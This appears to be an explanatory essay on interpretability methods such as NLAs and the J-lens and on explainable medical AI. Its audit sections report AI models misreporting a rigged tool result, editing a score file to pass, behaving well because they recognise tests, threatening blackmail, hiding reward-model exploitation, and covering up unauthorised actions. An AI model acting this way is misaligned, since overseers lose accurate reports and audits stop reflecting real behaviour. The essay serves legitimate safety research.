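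A persona vector can also measure something other than the trait it is named after. Answers written under a "sycophancy" instruction may be warmer and more enthusiastic as well as less honest, so the vector might give a high reading to deserved praise for a good essay. Sycophancy may also be more than one trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites a study that separated several sycophantic behaviours by their causes inside the model. A vector built from gushing praise might therefore miss a chatbot that calmly agrees with a user's mistaken belief about a medicine.

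### Turning an activation into text

Unlike a persona vector, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not require someone to choose in advance which trait to measure. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how they built NLAs for several of Anthropic's models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards them for a close match:

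score = 1 − rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation

Suppose the original activation is (0.6, 0.5, −0.2) and the reconstructor produces (0.5, 0.3, −0.2). The squared differences add up to 0.05. If guessing the average would give an error of 0.20, the score is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 0.75. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also encodes an activation and reconstructs it, but it encodes the activation as a list of feature strengths instead of text.

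This score does not reward a description for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on readable examples. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer began by imitating one model's guesses about another model's processing, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

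They also checked for a private code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor still did nearly as well, so most of the information it used was in the ordinary meaning of the text. That makes a code unlikely, but the descriptions could still be wrong.

### The tool result that Claude left out

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in 2026. In one test, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer, despite instructions to report results accurately.

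The user got the right number, but this behaviour would be dangerous in other circumstances. Someone who asks an assistant to look up a bank balance wants the figure the bank's system returned, even if the model predicted a different one.

According to the NLA's descriptions at successive tokens, Claude had worked out 491 before it ran the tool and later went back to that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

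They then checked the finding with an attribution graph, the method that traced the pre-eclampsia diagnosis. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the question, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The feature for 91 had more influence on the answer. This is good evidence for the account of where 491 came from. The conclusion about deception is weaker, because it depends on the NLA having missed nothing at the earlier tokens.

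NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Well before Claude switched languages, the descriptions referred to the language it would reply in, as if the user's English were a translation. In one transcript, the references to Russian began before the word "vodka", the obvious clue, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne".

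The NLA's output led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they confirmed this by checking the data itself. In some examples, the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. This kind of result is more useful than most explanations of a single output, because the developer can remove the faulty examples.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Training didn't reduce the rate of such errors, and the writing got worse.

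Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description is more likely to be right about a text's general theme than about a name or quotation, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes and distrust isolated details.

They could only establish these patterns for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim such as "the model suspects a trick" can't be checked against the text, so it could be less reliable without anyone knowing.

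The method also takes a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. That is practical for a few suspicious conversations but not for all of a chatbot's traffic.

### Signs that a model has recognised a test

An audit is a less reliable guide to ordinary use if the model behaves well because it has recognised the audit. Claude sometimes writes that a scenario looks like a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA's descriptions contained signs that Claude suspected a test much more often than Claude's own words did. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions contained these signs in 16 per cent of transcripts, though Claude never mentioned being tested.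 The figure was 26 per cent for a standard coding benchmark and under 1 per cent for real conversations.

The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of them referred to a test. This rule can magnify small errors. If the descriptions wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count. The low figure for real conversations suggests that such errors are rarer, at least in ordinary chat.

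Two experiments support the measure. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the figure fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations. The figure rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away.

The percentages are still only useful for comparisons. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Claude openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The 50 tokens often didn't include the passage where Claude wrote this, and the NLA found no sign of suspicion even in the tokens next to it.

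Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that rate responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to every recipe because its training had taught it that reward models give higher ratings to recipes with chocolate. Researchers created this problem deliberately, but it resembles the one with GPT-4o, in which training rewarded what pleased the raters.

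An AI agent then had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one. Agents that could search the text from the model's initial training did well without NLAs, because they often found the documents behind the idea almost immediately. A developer investigating its own model should probably search the training data first.

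### Words the model hasn't written

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for reading an activation as a ranked list of words, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

For each word, the method estimates how much a small change to each number in an activation would alter the word's score, at that token or later in the text. It averages these effects over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to one prompt and leaves a general readiness to produce the word. Leaving out a rescaling step, the reading is

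score for a word = sum of (number in the activation × its average effect on the word)

Suppose the activation is (0.5, 0.8, −0.1) and the average effects on "spider" are (0, 2, 1). The score for "spider" is 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. If the average effects on "painting" are (1, 0, 2), its score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so "spider" ranks higher.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answers "8" without writing the word "spider", but "spider" appears in the J-lens reading partway through the layers. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6", so the word was a step in the calculation.

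In another test they replaced "France" with "China" while Claude answered four questions about the country. The capital became Beijing, the language Chinese, the continent Asia and the currency the yuan. The same edit changed all four answers correctly, which would be unlikely if it had merely disrupted the model. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently repeated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

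The J-lens readings are harder to interpret in audits. In a test from the Opus 4.6 audit, Claude was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file containing the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the reading. "Realistic" appeared at the sentence where it decided to make the edit, which Anthropic thinks probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

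Anyone could see the edit without a J-lens by comparing the file before and after. The words from the J-lens can help show whether Claude was cheating or had misunderstood the task. But "data manipulation" is also an innocent term in programming, and a list of words doesn't show how they relate to each other. An auditor would need to remove the pattern behind the words and see whether Claude still changed the file.

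Anthropic ran this kind of test on the blackmail scenario with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail under normal conditions. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens reading before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the test may have depended partly on recognising that the scenario was artificial. Removing several patterns could also have disturbed other reasoning, but the result is a strong reason not to accept a clean audit without further checks.

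The basic J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Pre-eclampsia" is probably several tokens, so in the medical example the lens might show only related words. Readings from the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also found that some of the text used for the averages gave very noisy results. Their improved J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It found intermediate steps more reliably in their tests, which they describe as preliminary.

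### What a model can report about itself

Anthropic calls the patterns that the J-lens finds the J-space. They are relevant to whether users can learn about a chatbot's processing by asking it. Researchers told Claude that they might have inserted a thought. When they then added the pattern for "lightning", Claude reported that the thought was about lightning. When Claude silently chose soccer and researchers replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, Claude named rugby as the sport it had been thinking of.

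Such reports have at least some connection to the model's internal state. But the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, and Claude seems unable to report on most of the rest.

In an experiment with a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A user who asked this altered model which language it was working in would have got a confident answer that its own writing contradicted.

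The limit that may have kept Claude 3.5 Haiku from describing how it added 36 and 59 could also affect a flattering chatbot. If training on thumbs-up ratings has made praise more likely through processing outside the J-space, the chatbot could say "I praised your plan because it is original" and be wrong without intending to mislead.

Asking a model about another model's activations doesn't reliably solve this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained versions of Claude to answer specific questions about an activation. Slightly rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by about 10 per cent, and the models sometimes invented detailed answers. A question can lead a model to invent particular details, which is one reason the researchers prefer an NLA's unprompted descriptions.

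Anthropic named the J-space after a theory of consciousness in which the brain shares selected information through a "global workspace". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. Anthropic states that the experiments don't show that Claude can feel anything, and the evidence about faulty explanations doesn't depend on whether it can.

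### What outsiders could check

ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery in its replies within days, but they couldn't find the cause. Fortune reports that one well-known hacker compared what he said were ChatGPT's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback. Even if his copies were genuine, they could show only changes to the instructions, and OpenAI traced the problem mainly to training.

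As with other methods that read activations, outsiders can use NLAs and the J-lens only on open-weight models. Anthropic has released code for both, and Neuronpedia (2026) lets visitors try NLAs in a browser. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors, which a well-funded university could afford.

Outsiders may also have trouble reproducing a developer's published results on a closed model. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, then turned the edit into a steering vector, which made the model give odd numbers more often.

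That is a good causal test, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the researchers reported that the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and that they couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model. An outsider who also failed to reproduce it couldn't have known whether the result was fragile or mistaken.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to nearer-term work such as monitoring. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including research into the causes of unwanted behaviour.

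One reason is that models, including Anthropic's, now show less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps.

The other reason is a growing number of incidents to investigate. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A developer has to find out what led to such an action and explain it publicly. Investigators often need to know what the model's activations represented at the time, or which part of its instructions influenced it. They don't need a complete theory of the network for that, and none was needed to find the faulty translations.

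Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems on which the team can measure progress. Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models represent their situation and how training in one setting affects behaviour in others. The GPT-4o update illustrates why the effects of training matter, since OpenAI trained the model on users' ratings and got a chatbot that encouraged people's anger.

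## What justifies public trust

People trust a system if they rely on it, and the system is trustworthy if their reliance is justified. Suppose a health chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. Someone who accepts every answer trusts it too much on 20 questions, and someone who ignores it loses 80 good answers. Ideally, users would accept the 80 correct answers and doubt the other 20, but to do that they need some way to tell them apart.

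Official definitions of trustworthy AI focus on the system. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) summarises two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists characteristics that include reliability, safety, fairness, privacy and explainability. The EU's expert group on AI wants systems to be lawful, ethical and robust, and its seven requirements include human oversight and accountability. Explainability is only one of many criteria, so a system could explain its answers well and still be unsafe or unfair. People can also trust a system for reasons unrelated to these criteria, as the users who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

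### Surveys of public opinion

Surveys can measure trust but not trustworthiness. If an advertising campaign raised the share of people who trust a chatbot from 50 to 70 per cent, the chatbot would still make as many mistakes as before.

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026) asked Americans about discussing information from AI with their doctors. Of the 524 who recalled doing so, 58 per cent described the doctor's reaction as collaborative or positive, and 24 per cent as neutral. Some patients evidently rely on AI enough to take its answers to an appointment, where a doctor can check them. But the respondents came from an online panel and don't represent the US population. About two-thirds were men, and only 4 per cent were aged 18 to 29.

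A general question such as "Do you trust AI in medicine?" is hard to interpret, because a person may trust a chatbot to explain a blood test but not to choose a cancer drug. A citizens' jury, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss it before answering, can consider a more precise question. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) cites a jury study in which participants were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings. That seems reasonable, since a patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, while someone refused a loan also wants grounds to object.

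Most of the bank executives in the FT Longitude survey were open to using a less transparent model if it performed better. Their customers might answer differently, because wrongly refusing a loan harms the borrower more than the bank.

### Longer explanations, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell an LLM's right answers from its wrong ones. They recruited 301 Americans online and showed each 40 questions with an LLM's answers, usually with an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities, which participants never saw.

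The table shows how often a right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one. This is the AUROC from the section on hospital notes, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and type of question | Model's own probabilities | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were fairly informative about which answers were right, but readers of the explanations got very little of that information.

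In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. Yet the long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, which was about nine words long. The models are old, but the finding is about how people judge explanations, so it probably applies to newer models that write just as fluently.

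People also gave lower estimates when an answer began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore proposed that a model's wording should follow its probabilities, with "I am not sure" for low ones, "I am somewhat sure" for middling ones and "I am sure" for high ones. They tested this on data they already had, using only the estimates for which the wording happened to follow the rule. In those cases, people's estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to its actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer could apply the rule using only the model's output probabilities, without studying its internals.

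The stated reasons can still be false. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it invented a reason for doubt, writing that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions either. In the multiple-choice tests, participants chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and the rule didn't make their choices more accurate. Most of them didn't know enough to find the right answer once they doubted the model's, whereas a doctor in the same position could order another test.

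### Explanations of biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. An AI model estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent.

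| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

Researchers deliberately biased one AI model to give a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost when they used biased models. Even that may be chance, because the data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

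These were image models, not LLMs. The same bias might be harder to catch in an LLM. The heat map at least highlighted the bones, while an LLM that based its answer on a patient's age could write a convincing paragraph about the lungs.

Explanations have helped in some studies. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have made them more accurate. Suppose a system's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations raise the share of advice that people follow from 70 to 90 per cent, whether or not it is right. People will then follow 16 more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones. A study that included only the 80 correct cases would not measure that harm.

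*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding an explanation raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. In another, 118 people rated counterfactual explanations above two other kinds for understanding and trust. But they weren't medical experts, and their ratings don't show that the system deserved their trust.

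A placebo can show whether the content of an explanation matters, as the random factors did in the second experiment with fraud analysts. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a medical version in which researchers shuffled the reasons for an AI's recommended insulin doses, pairing each factor with another factor's contribution, without telling the doctors. If doctors do as well with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the content of the reasons didn't help them.

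*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to filter out misleading explanations. A conventional model predicts whether a patient has diabetes, and an LLM with access to medical texts makes its own prediction and explains it. The doctor sees the LLM's explanation only if the two predictions agree.

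In a preliminary test, the conventional model was right for 75 per cent of patients and the LLM for 71 per cent, and they agreed on 82 per cent. Because there were only two possible answers, both must have been right for 64 per cent of patients and both wrong for 18 per cent. About 22 per cent of the explanations that passed the filter (18 of every 82) therefore supported a wrong prediction, which is only slightly below the conventional model's overall error rate of 25 per cent.

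### Choosing a model people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on separate explanations of opaque models. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If it is right for 90 per cent of people, the other 10 per cent get a false explanation and can't tell that it is false.

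Rudin would use models simple enough to read. One example comes from criminal justice, where US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The program that found the rules minimises

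share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, it adds a rule only if that cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A short list also means fewer clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. A defendant can also see that the first rule counts his sex against him, and can question that in court.

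Rudin suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are.

Rudin's evidence that readable models are equally accurate is strongest for data that already consists of meaningful factors, such as age and prior offences. Hospitals want LLMs largely because they can process free text, such as discharge summaries, which a list of three rules cannot. One option is to have an LLM extract facts from the notes, have a nurse check them, and use a readable scorecard to turn them into a recommendation. Orgad and colleagues cite a system of this type, which combined GPT-4 with rule-based programs to extract clinical data and let radiologists audit the results.

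Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar middle position. He doubts that very simple models are feasible in medicine, but favours neural networks with some readable parts, such as one that examines mammograms using case-based reasoning, as radiologists do. This approach helps less with a general chatbot, because nobody can list in advance the facts that every conversation will need.

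### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Hatherley and colleagues criticise the opposite view, which the philosopher Alex John London defended in 2019. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He argued that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. What matters to patients, in his view, is that a treatment works. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, and that model misses more cancers, patients may die as a result.

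Understanding can also be mistaken. For years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because the theory of the time predicted this would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Doctors therefore need to measure what happens to patients even when the explanation for a treatment makes medical sense.

Grote objects that trial results for AI models don't transfer to new settings as well as trial results for drugs do. A model can fail if a hospital uses different cameras or treats different kinds of patients. Grote cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on things like text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders, which may have no connection with Covid-19 at another hospital.

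Hatherley and colleagues add that an accurate diagnosis helps only if doctors act on it, and that people are more likely to ignore advice from a system they find opaque. A less accurate system that is easier to understand could therefore help patients more.

A supporter of London's view can reply that researchers can measure both effects by running a trial in several hospitals and counting deaths and complications instead of correct diagnoses. This is a good answer to Hatherley and colleagues, but it is less convincing for LLMs that, unlike aspirin, change often, because a supplier may replace the version in the trial before the results come out.

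### Doubts about explaining one prediction

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reject heat maps and similar explanations as a reason to trust a single medical prediction. Hatherley and colleagues cite them among critics who point out that such explanations only approximate the model and so add a new source of uncertainty. The doctor then has to judge both the prediction and the explanation.

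Good evidence supports these doubts. Rudin shows an image of a dog with heat maps for two possible labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the model used but not how it used them. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes research in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. Some clinics already use heat maps for quality control.

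Babic and colleagues make a similar case and call the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. The doctor feels better informed but knows little more about the model. Similarly, the fraud analysts were more confident with explanations but no more accurate.

Developers have nevertheless used explanations to find serious problems, including faulty training examples that made Claude switch languages. This is compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts, because developers look for patterns across many cases and can confirm what they find, while a doctor has little time and only one patient's case to go on.

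Methods for LLMs have also improved since 2021. The researchers who traced the pre-eclampsia diagnosis checked their graph by intervening in the model, which gives much better evidence about a single answer than a heat map does. But tracing is still too slow and unreliable for a doctor to use on a ward.

### Explanations that change a decision

Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by whether it leads someone to make a useful decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Their criteria are how precisely the research specifies an action and how well anyone has tested it. "This feature may be relevant to fairness" scores low on both. "Remove these translated training examples" is precise, and a developer can test it by retraining the model and checking whether the problem disappears.

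They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simple alternatives such as rewriting the prompt. Interpretability methods often do badly in such comparisons. They cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which prompting and further training often controlled LLMs better. The hospital-notes study had a similar result.

Some researchers consider this standard too narrow. David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work is valuable and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible.

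A bigger problem for public trust is that a useful action may leave other dangers undiscovered. A developer who fixes one cause of biased advice has shown that the fix works, but not that the model has no other bias. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is still a largely unsolved problem, even for open-weight models.

### A hospital chooses an LLM

Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads emergency notes and warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital treats 20,000 emergency patients a year, 400 of whom have sepsis. System A is a closed LLM that issues warnings directly and detects 90 per cent of cases. System B uses an LLM to extract eight facts from the notes, then applies a readable scorecard to decide whether to issue a warning. It detects 86 per cent.

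System A detects 360 cases, and the more readable System B detects 344, or 16 fewer. If doctors act on 80 per cent of A's correct warnings and 90 per cent of B's, though, 288 patients benefit from A and about 310 from B. The hospital can't work out these percentages from the systems' accuracy. It also needs to know how often doctors act on false warnings, since the study of biased X-ray models suggests that a readable reason won't necessarily stop doctors from doing so.

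The four positions would lead the hospital to ask for different evidence:

| Evidence | Readable models (Rudin's view) | Proof from trials (London's view) | Doubt about single explanations (Ghassemi's view) | Useful explanations (Orgad's view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | A against B on the same patients | Each system against current care, counting deaths | Results that don't depend on doctors judging the explanations | Doctors' decisions with and without explanations |
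| Subgroup results | Effect of each scorecard item on each group | Missed cases and outcomes for each group | Error rates for each group, not reassuring examples | A cause for any gap, and a tested fix |
| Internal checks | A scorecard that staff can read in full | None, if the trial is good enough | Checks by developers across many cases | Checks that beat simpler methods |
| Monitoring | Regular comparison of extracted facts with notes | New measurements after every update | Actual errors, not doctors' confidence | Warnings that name a fault staff can fix |
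| Appeal | A way to correct a fact or dispute a rule | Review by a second doctor | Review without the model's explanation | Reasons that help a patient or doctor object |
| Liability | Supplier answers for harm from an opaque model | Hospital answers for uses the trial didn't cover | No blame for the doctor just because an explanation was available | Records that let investigators find the cause |

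These demands are mostly compatible, but the hospital may not be able to afford them all. The trial should come first, because it is the only one that shows whether patients do better. If A and B then perform about equally well, B is the better choice, since staff can check and correct it more easily.

Subgroup results require a larger trial than the main result does. If a tenth of the hospital's sepsis patients, or 40 people a year, belong to one minority, a trial of about five weeks would include only four of them, too few to show whether the system misses more cases in that group.

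Simulated patients can provide some of the missing evidence. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a trial in which 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, and proposed treatment before and after receiving AI advice. The physicians knew the trial was about AI, but not that it also examined the effect of the patient's race and sex, so they had no reason to adjust their behaviour.

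The hospital has to rely on the supplier for internal checks on System A, but the contract can require those checks and advance notice of updates. Equal outcomes in one trial aren't enough, because a new prompt might trigger a hidden bias, as the mortgage study suggests. After each update, the hospital could run the old and new versions on 1,000 stored notes and ask doctors to review every case where the outputs differ.

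Appeals must work faster for a sepsis warning system than for a loan decision. A refused borrower can use a legal right to an explanation weeks later, but untreated sepsis can kill within hours. Patients and their families need a way to call a second doctor immediately, including when the system has issued no warning.

Liability affects how careful the supplier will be. Rudin points out that companies can profit from an opaque model without being responsible for its individual mistakes. The hospital could forbid the supplier from disclaiming liability, as Utah did in its acne pilot.

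Patients can't assess most of this evidence, and Grote thinks that asking them to interpret technical explanations overburdens them. He would have doctors or consent forms give them general information about how the model works. The hospital could also publish how many sepsis cases the system misses each year in each group of patients, so that outside experts can check whether the public is right to rely on it.
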